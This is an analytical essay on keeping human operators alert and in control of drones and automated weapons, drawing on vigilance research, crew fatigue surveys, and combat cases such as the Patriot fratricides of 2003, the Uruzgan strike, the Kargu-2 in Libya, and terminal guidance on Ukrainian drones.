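Most of the evidence on drones concerns how busy operators are. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) describes an experiment by Cummings and Nehme (2009) that recorded the share of time each operator spent working the controls. Performance was best in the middle of the range and dropped at both ends. But this measure counts an operator who is watching the video intently as idle. The result is reasonable evidence against both extremes, but a commander can't use it to work out where the middle lies for a particular crew and mission.

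### Why people miss more as a watch goes on

During the Second World War, British radar operators hunting submarines missed more contacts the longer they watched. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced it with a pointer that moved around a dial one step at a time and occasionally jumped two steps. In his 1948 results, people noticed about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 74% in the second, then got only slightly worse over the rest of the two hours.

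One explanation for the loss of alertness is that the task is so dull that arousal drops and the mind wanders. The rival explanation is that watching for a faint, rare signal is hard work and uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for the second explanation in 2008, noting that people rate these tasks as demanding and stressful, and that detection suffers more when the signal is harder to make out.

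The two explanations lead to nearly opposite advice. If the operator is under-stimulated, a force should give her more to do, perhaps by lowering the level of automation. If her attention is depleted, more work will deplete it further, and she needs a rest.

Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, applies a related dispute to drones. In 2013 Peter Hancock blamed the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, on typical laboratory displays, which bore people and limit their control in ways that real operations may not. Warm and his colleagues had argued in the 1990s that automation increasingly turns operators into monitors, however good the display is, and so makes a decrement more likely. A 2005 experiment by Warm's group found a decrement in a simulated drone task, so the problem isn't limited to displays with dials and pointers.

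Part of the decrement may reflect caution rather than a loss of ability. People who see few targets come to expect few, and they start to want stronger evidence before they report one. They then miss more real targets but also raise fewer false alarms. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found signs of this stricter standard, weaker perception and lapses of attention within a single task. Both camps are therefore probably partly right, and the best remedy probably differs between operators and between hours of the night.

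A US Army experiment gives some support to the under-stimulation account. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, put 22 soldiers in a drone simulator for two hours with about 4 events a minute and two hours with about 19. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. In the quiet condition, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15, and then stayed near 80% for the rest of the session. In the busy condition, it averaged about 91%, with no significant decline.

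The case for keeping people busy is weaker than the averages suggest. The combined analysis of both conditions found no significant effect, so the contrast depends on testing each condition separately. Accuracy also fell in the busy condition when the soldiers came back for a second session. Most of the soldiers were not drone operators.

More events don't always make an operator more alert. In classic laboratory tasks, people usually do worse when they have to inspect more harmless items to find the same number of targets. The extra events in the Army task, by contrast, called for a keypress. A recognition program that fills the screen with false alarms could keep an operator busy without improving her vigilance.

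### Four hours with very little to do

The best-known test of boredom in drone supervision comes from Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own routes and took almost an hour to cross the map. One target appeared each hour, and the participant had to identify it and approve any attack. The software asked for a decision on its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

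The researchers filmed the participants, who sat three to a room with food, magazines, internet access and their own phones. Participants spent about 44% of the time distracted, 34% focused only on the screen, and 22% watching it while they ate, stretched or chatted. Full attention declined over the first hours and then levelled off. Even so, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that reactions to the system's prompts generally got faster. Practice may have made up for some of the lost attention.

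The mission required the participants to work the controls for only about 2% of the time, but they did so for about 11% because they kept revising plans and ordering searches that nobody had asked for. Their total activity was about the same whether the prompts came every 10 minutes or every 30. Small changes to the automation may therefore have little effect on how busy an operator is when she has so much spare time.

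Participants who intervened more found targets sooner and destroyed hostile ones faster, but their vehicles were worse at keeping track of targets already found, because the interventions disrupted the automatic tracking. Participants chose how active to be, so differences between them may partly explain the link between intervening and better searching.

The top performer mostly kept watching the screen. The runner-up scored only 1% less but was distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. Mastracchio and colleagues suggest that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently and checking the screen regularly between distractions.

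This strategy is reasonable if events can wait for the operator, as they mostly could here, but it is dangerous under management by exception. An operator who looks up every five minutes could miss an entire 30-second countdown and might still have an excellent average score over four hours.

It is hard to solve the alertness problem by choosing different operators. New Atlas reports that the most conscientious participants in the MIT study stayed the most alert but also hesitated the most to fire a weapon, which might be good or bad depending on the target. Gamers were slower to destroy hostile targets in the four-hour session, but *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) found that gaming experience was associated with better performance and less distress in a busier simulation. A test that selects suitable operators for busy missions could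 therefore select the wrong people for quiet ones.

### Boredom and fatigue in Predator crews

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) tested 28 members of Predator crews in Nevada. Unlike the MIT volunteers, who could go home and sleep normally, these crews worked rotating shifts on missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. Their average reaction time was 10.9% longer after a shift than before it, with the largest change on the night shift. The slowest tenth of their responses, which matter more for safety than the average, slowed by 17.8%.

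In a simulator, the pilots' errors in holding a set airspeed nearly tripled over a shift, while their altitude errors fell by about 16%, so a supervisor who checked only altitude would have thought they were improving.

The crews reported moderate or greater boredom, and those who were more bored responded more slowly. Fatigue was at least as serious. About 54% of the sample met survey criteria for shift work sleep disorder, compared with about 7% of a reference group who flew aboard AWACS radar planes. The survey can't replace a medical diagnosis, but the gap is large. Every pilot and sensor operator was within the official limits on flying hours.

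The squadron then moved its pilots from weekly to monthly shift rotation, with three days off after every six on duty. A year later, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators and found no significant reduction in fatigue (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, 2008). Respondents slept an average of 6.4 hours a day, and about 41% said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the control station during a very boring period.

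The main problem was understaffing. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, while the Air Force required 12. The researchers simulated other rosters and found none better than the existing one. So a force can't blame an operator's drowsiness on automation alone, or expect to fix it by changing the automation level.

These surveys are about twenty years old, and each covers one small, hard-pressed squadron. They are good evidence of what happened when demand for drone flights grew faster than the supply of crews, but weaker evidence about a well-staffed unit today.

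### Taking over after watching

An operator may be rested and awake but still not understand the situation well enough to step in. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system gave different amounts of help, from advice to making the whole decision, and then failed. After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had decided on their own. They had seen much of the same information but understood it less well.

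In a 1999 study, Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on a wider range of automation levels. Automation helped most when it carried out actions for people, as long as it worked properly. But when it failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out some of the actions themselves.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping with failures. The harm was most marked once the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. But in 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they couldn't find this trade-off when trained operators ran a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Experienced crews may have ways of keeping up that students in a short experiment lack.

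Experiments with automated cars show that people differ widely in how quickly they take back control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to do so when there was no emergency. With nothing else to do, the typical driver took about 4.6 seconds, but times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Reading a magazine raised the typical time to about 6 seconds. These figures are not estimates for drones, because an operator deciding whether to stop a strike has more to work out than a driver on an empty motorway. But they show why a force should base a veto window on its slowest operators in realistic conditions, rather than on the average.

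Endsley's results also show that an alert operator doesn't necessarily understand the situation. An alarm will wake her in a second, but she won't learn from it that the men by the truck arrived with two children an hour ago.

### When there is too much to do

The same mission can bore one crew member and overload another. Sibley and colleagues describe the usual crew of three as a mission commander, a pilot and an operator for the camera and other sensors. While the drone circles over a village, the pilot may have nothing to do while the sensor operator moves the camera constantly. An automation level that suits the pilot at that moment would not help the sensor operator. If troops then come under fire nearby, all three are busy.

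Overload becomes more likely when one person supervises several drones. In Lin's simulation, more frequent events raised operators' workload and distress. The choice between two intermediate levels of automation did not affect workload, but it changed how much operators relied on the automation. A higher level therefore does not necessarily reduce workload, since the operator may spend the time saved checking the automation's work.

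Better displays can help without changing who makes the decision. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) had 30 volunteers each run six simulated drones through 170 short reconnaissance and strike tasks. An improved screen turned a drone's time bar red when five seconds or less remained and suggested which drone to deal with first. The volunteers completed 97.3% of the tasks with it and 95.4% with an ordinary screen. The gain is small, partly because they already completed nearly all the tasks with the ordinary screen.

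Strikes bring a different kind of strain. A crew may watch a man for days, kill him and then stay to look at what the missile did. J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that emotional arousal can narrow attention, so a crew focused on the target during an attack might overlook a person walking into the edge of the picture.

Long-term stress seems to have more ordinary causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots said they were under high operational stress, as did 44% of pilots of the unarmed Global Hawk. The main causes in the survey were long hours, changing shifts, too few people and the "mind numbing" work of watching sensor feeds.

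Strikes can still harm crews psychologically. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3% of 1,084 Air Force drone operators had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. But automating weapon release would not spare crews from seeing the results or change their roster.

### Does a lower level keep the operator alert?

Lowering the level of automation can help a bored operator when she has time to spare and the work she takes back concerns the decision she may have to make. It also needs no extra staff and raises no legal difficulty. If she has to judge whether a vehicle is a target, for example, she could follow it with the camera herself or record who gets in and out. She would then know what had happened there recently when the software proposes something.

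Giving the sensor operator unrelated work is a much less promising way to keep her alert. If she has to steer the drone by hand, she is busier, but she learns nothing about the people on the road and has less time to look at them. Manual steering also brings back the errors that the autopilot prevented. Requiring her approval at every step doesn't guarantee that she stays involved either, because clicking "accept" on a long run of boxes soon becomes as routine as watching them.

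In *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012), people watched for threats from a simulated unmanned vehicle while also detecting changes on a map. Automating the driving appeared to disengage them from the task. Workload rose and performance fell when the experiment varied this automation with the demands of the task, so handing back the driving in quiet periods may not help. A beep that helped people notice things improved performance but increased effort and time pressure.

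So a lower level of automation is worth trying on a long, quiet watch, for one relevant task at a time, and a force should measure whether detection improves. On a busy mission, a lower level mostly adds to the operator's workload. Whoever lowers it should do so well before a decision is due, because an operator who takes back a task during a crisis has to do the work without the understanding she would have gained by doing it earlier.

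### Shorter watches, added tasks and a second operator

Rest has better support than most other ways of keeping operators alert. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off kept up their early performance. In 2015 William Helton and Paul Russell compared interruptions to a vigilance task and found that rest restored detection better than switching to other work, which fits the view that watching depletes attention.

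Thompson and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Barnes and Matz of Army drone crews on flights of 3 hours and of 8 to 10 hours. At night, crews on the long flights detected fewer targets and reacted more slowly, but crews on the short flights did not. Shorter watches need more people, however, and information can be lost at each handover if the operator going off duty doesn't tell her replacement what she knows about the scene.

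Adding tasks is simpler, but the results are mixed. Kelley and colleagues had some soldiers keep a camera on a target by hand while they did the main task, and gave others a few minutes of bright light. Neither remedy showed a reliable benefit, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one with only five people in each of two groups and ten in the third.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Cummings (2013) compared two four-hour sessions, one with alerts that call the operator's attention back to the screen and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not those who could keep watching unaided. A force could let crews switch the alerts off, but the people who most need them might be the first to do so.

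Two operators can take turns to rest, but having both watch at once helps less than it might seem, because each may assume the other is checking. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulator were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots, both busy with their laptops, flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while the autopilot kept the aircraft level.

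Adding a second person works better if that person has a separate job. For example, one could study the video without seeing the software's labels while the other handles the software's proposals. Sibley and colleagues cite research in which teams with flexible roles coped better with unplanned events, though they spent more time coordinating. If a crew is short of sleep, extra people should probably be used to share out the shifts before more are added to the control room at once.

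### Can sensors detect a lapse?

If operators cannot reliably notice their own drowsiness, sensors might detect it for them. Several measures do respond to drowsiness, but each also responds to other things.

| Measure | What it records | What it suggests | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze tracking | Where the eyes point | Which parts of the screen she has checked | She may look without taking anything in |
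| Eyelid closure | The share of time the eyes are mostly shut | Drowsiness | A bored person can daydream with her eyes open |
| Pupil size | The pupil's diameter | Mental effort, which widens it | Light changes it far more |
| Heart rate and its variability | The heartbeat, and changes in the gap between beats | Stress and effort | Movement, caffeine, fitness and breathing |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Drowsiness, effort or engagement | Blinks, muscle activity and differences between people |
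| Use of the controls | Clicks and keystrokes | How busy she is | Careful watching leaves no trace |

The measures also work at different speeds. Gaze tracking can show within seconds that the operator has not looked at a new message, but a standard short recording of heart-rate variability takes five minutes, much longer than a 30-second countdown.

A sensor that tracks a group's average well may still be useless for monitoring one person at a given moment. In Kelley and colleagues' experiment, frontal theta, a type of brain activity, averaged 0.855 in the busy condition and 0.849 in the quiet one. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody could use it to predict whether a particular soldier was about to miss a target.

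Eyelid closure is one of the best-supported measures of alertness. In the late 1990s, David Dinges and colleagues kept 14 people awake for 42 hours and compared readings from several devices with their lapses on a reaction test. Eyelid closure tracked the lapses most consistently from person to person, while some of the EEG and blink measures worked well for certain people and badly for others. But the participants were severely sleep-deprived, so the results provide little evidence about a rested operator whose mind is wandering.

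Many detectors reach high accuracy only after engineers tune them to the wearer, and the tuning may not last. James Christensen and colleagues found in 2012 that programs trained to judge a person's workload from bodily signals became less accurate for the same person on other days.

Accuracy is lower still for people the program wasn't trained on. In 2022, Jian Cui and colleagues trained an EEG program to tell alert from drowsy drivers in a simulator. They trained it on 10 of 11 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each person. It was right about 78% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. The older methods they compared it with scored between 53% and 73%.

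That figure would produce many false alarms in a control room. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 78% of drowsy minutes and 78% of alert ones, and the operator is drowsy for 50 minutes out of 1,000. It would catch 39 of the drowsy minutes but also flag about 209 alert ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. Rare targets cause the same problem for recognition software. A crew would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and if a system changed the automation level in response to them, most of those changes would be wrong.

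Before a force buys such a detector, it should ask how many lapses the detector catches, and how many false warnings it gives per hour, in operators whose data weren't used to develop it. Meanwhile, the force could test operators more directly with a method from airport security, where systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. A drone's control station could occasionally insert fake targets into surveillance video, as long as the software removed each one as soon as the operator responded and kept it out of anything that could lead to a strike. This would measure how well the operator spots targets, which is the ability the force depends on, but it wouldn't explain why she missed one.

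## Where has the level been set in combat, and what happened?

Most experiments on trust and alertness took place in simulators, where an operator's mistakes kill nobody. There are far fewer cases from combat, and armed forces keep many of the details secret. But official inquiries into a few disasters describe problems that the experiments leave out, such as equipment that never arrived and an order whose full effect the person giving it didn't understand.

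The best-documented case is Patriot, a US Army ground-based system rather than a drone. It fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, and its crew can select how much of an engagement the computer handles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx defences and radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy. In defined conditions, all of them can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, and some have been in service for decades.

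### Patriot's two settings

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the system has a semi-automatic mode (management by consent), in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode (management by exception), in which it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

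Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. The Army was pleased with the results and kept using the automatic mode.

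### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") request, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

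The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the British inquiry found that the crew had complied with them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit display didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that its missiles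 launched automatically.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder. The longer British list of causes is more useful, because some transponders will always fail and an air defence system has to cope when they do.

The level of automation in use is not entirely clear. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, which sounds like consent. The Defense Science Board (2005), reviewing Patriot's performance in the war as a whole, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". The difference may have mattered little in practice, because the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew trained that way, with a minute to decide, will approve nearly everything the software proposes. The British inquiry thought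 that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

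Under the standby arrangement, a human still gave a kind of consent, but through an order that sounded like preparation. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot what this meant. A commander who lowers the level of automation with an improvised switch therefore has to make sure everyone on the network knows what the switch does.

The official inquiry gave more weight to the operators' role. According to a December 2004 *Washington Post* report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, military investigators traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he seems right on this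 point. It is a lot to expect someone to recognise within seconds that a launch they didn't mean to order is heading for the wrong target.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts eleven engagements by US units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The other 82% or so were against real enemy missiles, a share that would look respectable in a test of recognition software.

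Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board estimated that some 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone. The encrypted IFF that should have protected the aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. Operational tests had also shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this.

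The software was only partly at fault. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### The Patriot crews

The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre later asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Nobody measured how alert the crews were on the nights in question, though. The British account describes people who were awake and acted promptly. They lacked information about the airspace around them and had little practice in questioning what the screen showed.

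Hawley's 2007 report describes inexperienced people in key positions and training by rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley diagnosed automation bias and traced it to decisions that designers and trainers had made years earlier.

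The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system. Hawley agreed, but by 2017 he doubted that this would be enough. People are poor at supervising a machine for long periods, and he argued that with a badly trained crew, the system is effectively fully automatic whatever mode it is set to. The Army started teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but according to Hawley it did not make the training much longer.

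After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but it in effect removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so the coalition never learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

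### Uruzgan: misidentification without the software

Automation played very little part in a strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. The strike is therefore a useful check on the idea, easily drawn from Patriot, that people identify targets better without software.

A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles by video for hours in support of an American special forces team on the ground. People studied the video, described it to the ground commander and decided to attack. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The helicopter attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12 others, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

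The people involved knew they needed positive identification (PID) before a strike. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the investigation file, quotes the controller who directed aircraft for the ground team as saying "We really need PID" to start dropping bombs. The ground commander let the situation develop for several hours. But he still attacked without clearly understanding who was in the vehicles or which way they were going, because he believed insurgents were trying to outflank his troops.

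The investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Investigators called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). In a 2011 reconstruction for the same newspaper, David Cloud described how analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children near the vehicles and the crew disputed it. The command posts also failed to weigh the evidence properly. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two of lower rank.

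The crew's failure looks more like confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe whatever fits what one already believes, than boredom or fatigue, which aren't listed as causes in the published findings. Confirmation bias works much like automation bias, except that the first idea comes from a person's guess instead of a label on the screen. The strike also shows the limits of adding a second observer. The analysts in Florida had a separate job and raised the right doubt, but they could only comment, and the strike could go ahead before anyone resolved their objection.

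Similarly, in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American personnel watched a car for eight hours, decided it was an imminent threat to US forces at the airport, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as the Department of Defense (2021) acknowledged. More time to decide does little to prevent such errors if everyone uses it to confirm their first impression.

The two strikes show that a low level of automation does not guarantee correct identification. They cannot show how often people misidentify targets, because investigators examine disasters and not the thousands of hours in which crews correctly held their fire. Human judgement therefore cannot be compared with Patriot's two errors in eleven.

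### Libya: what the UN panel established

In 2021 many newspapers reported that a drone had hunted down people in Libya without human control, perhaps for the first time. The story came from one paragraph in a long report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. The drone was the Turkish company STM's Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries explosives and dives into its target.

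The panel described a 2020 offensive by forces allied to Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, against Khalifa Haftar's forces. It said Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It also said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

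The best-established point is that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. The panel listed its transfer there as a violation of the embargo, identified in May 2020, and held Turkey responsible. The panel's account of the attacks is much vaguer. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and the passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

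A later sentence in the panel's report does mention "significant casualties", but this most naturally refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, because the sentence begins "These suffered" and comes straight after one about the Pantsirs. A press article in the ICRC casebook, a Red Cross collection of cases for teaching the law of war, applied the phrase to Haftar's forces instead.

Even the drone's abilities are in dispute. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 could operate manually or autonomously, but said only that it "purports" to use machine learning. After the panel's report came out, STM, the drone's manufacturer, denied that it could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had good reason to play the feature down at the time.

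The phrase "without data connectivity" is also ambiguous. It could describe a drone that searches for its own targets, or one that finishes an attack on a target an operator has already chosen. The panel's term for the capability, "fire, forget and find", suggests the first, but it doesn't prove that anyone used the drone that way. No public source shows what rules the operators had, how well the drone identified targets or how alert the operators were. The case is evidence that such weapons had probably reached a battlefield by 2020, but it provides almost no information about how they perform.

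### Ukraine: drones that steer themselves at the end

Drones that finish an attack on their own, after a person has chosen the target, are easier to find in Ukraine. Both armies fly large numbers of first-person-view drones, small aircraft loaded with explosives that a pilot steers into the target by live video. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where jammers near the target can disrupt it and trees, buildings or hills can block it as the drone descends.

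Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, the software locks on to that part of the picture, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, with or without a link. Of the four stages of a task, this automates acting but not deciding, and Directive 3000.09 would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The automatic part is also short. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in about 18 seconds, though nobody can call it off then if the link is dead.

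Terminal guidance doesn't improve target identification and can make it worse. Engineers are trying to make the lock work from further away, but a longer automatic run forces the pilot to decide earlier, from a poorer picture. A truck is a quarter as many pixels across at 1,000 metres as at 250 metres.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to about 70% or 80%. These figures rest on accounts from the Ukrainian side, and there is no published trial to check them against. The starting rate is also uncertain. In July 2024 an official at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, told Reuters that hit rates in most units were falling to between 30% and 50%, and could be as low as 10% for new pilots. That claim also comes from a party to the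 war. If the unaided rate was nearer 50%, the gain from terminal guidance is much smaller than Bondar reported.

Claims about the scale of use come from interested parties as well. Auterion, a drone software company, said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. That figure covers deliveries and doesn't show how many kits pilots used or how well they worked. After Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, its security service said that some drones had lost their signal and continued along planned routes using artificial intelligence, but no one else has vouched for this.

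Some drones may go further and choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets without an operator. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but the self-targeting drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 suggests that it was plausible.

### How much of this was jamming?

Armies have more than one way to attack through jamming, and the alternatives make it easier to see why they chose automation.

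| Type of control | Who picks the target | Effect of jamming the control link | Can the operator stop a late attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio control | Operator | Usually ends the attack | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Radio control with terminal guidance | Operator | Little, once the software has locked on | Only while the link lasts |
| Fibre-optic cable | Operator | None | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
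| Software that searches by itself | Software, within limits people set | None, if there is no link | No, if there is no link |

The row on cables is the most informative. Both armies have flown many drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot keeps full control until impact, and the level of automation stays the same. If armies had adopted terminal guidance mainly because they trusted the software or worried about drowsy pilots, they would have gained very little from the cable. Its popularity suggests that the main problem was losing the radio link, and that cables and automation were two ways to solve it. Terminal guidance is still useful because cables are heavy, snag and limit the drone's range.

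Even in Ukraine, jamming is only one reason to automate terminal guidance. It also helps when hills block the signal, and it lets less skilled pilots hit moving vehicles. Trust in target recognition still affects where the automation stops. Software can follow a patch of pixels that a person has marked much more easily than it can decide whether an unfamiliar vehicle is a lawful target, which is a good reason to automate only the tracking.

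Jamming explains much less in the other cases. Patriot was given an automatic mode because ballistic missiles are so fast. In Uruzgan the video link worked, but people misinterpreted the video. In Libya the UN panel reported that a Turkish system had jammed the drones of Haftar's forces, who were fighting the side with the Kargu-2. The panel did not say that jamming by Haftar's forces had led anyone to use an autonomous mode.

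When jamming does drive the choice, it gives a force a reason to automate more but no new evidence that more automation is safe, because a detector that confuses tractors with tanks does so just as often under jamming.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

Several air forces are developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, and policy for these jets has come before their use in combat. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. Its first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both flew for the first time in 2025. They are meant to fly themselves while a person gives them tasks, so flying is highly automated from the start.

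The level for weapons is less clear. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told the Associated Press in May 2024 that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft used weapons. But "oversight" could mean approving each shot or only having a chance to stop it. Directive 3000.09 makes a clearer distinction, based on whether an operator or the aircraft selects the target.

Boeing's account of a December 2025 test in Australia suggests that it used consent. The company said its uncrewed MQ-28 shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of an E-7A, a radar and command aircraft, authorised the engagement. A planned test against a single target is an easy test of this arrangement, because the crew had time to consider the shot and already knew that the drone was there to be shot down.

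Who gives the approval is still undecided. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* describes a trade-off between reacting quickly and making the best use of the force as a whole. For missions that need fast adjustments, it favours control by the mission leader in the air, with a fast, high-capacity data link and software designed around the pilot's limits. A nearby controller also makes jamming harder, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A transmitter on a fighter 20 kilometres away delivers a signal 100 times stronger than it would from 200 kilometres.

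The disadvantage is that the nearest human is a pilot busy flying a fighter and avoiding missiles. That pilot has little attention left for judging an uncrewed aircraft's proposed target, and may approve it as quickly as the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado. Giving the decision to a second crew member or to the crew of an aircraft like the E-7A would leave more time for judgement, but the approval would have to travel over a longer link, which an enemy could jam more easily.

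## How should the level be set when the three factors disagree?

In 2006 Robert Taylor, one of the researchers behind the PACT scheme, wrote a paper for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) on how people should supervise uncrewed aircraft. He argued that the amount of supervision should depend on the mission's context and the rules of engagement, and that nobody should approve a strike only because a target met preset recognition criteria.

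A criterion of this kind might be a score of at least 0.9 for "tank" inside a marked area. Whoever writes it before take-off has to guess what the drone will find. By the time the drone arrives, the tank may be a wreck or a bus may have stopped beside it, and the tank could still meet the criterion.

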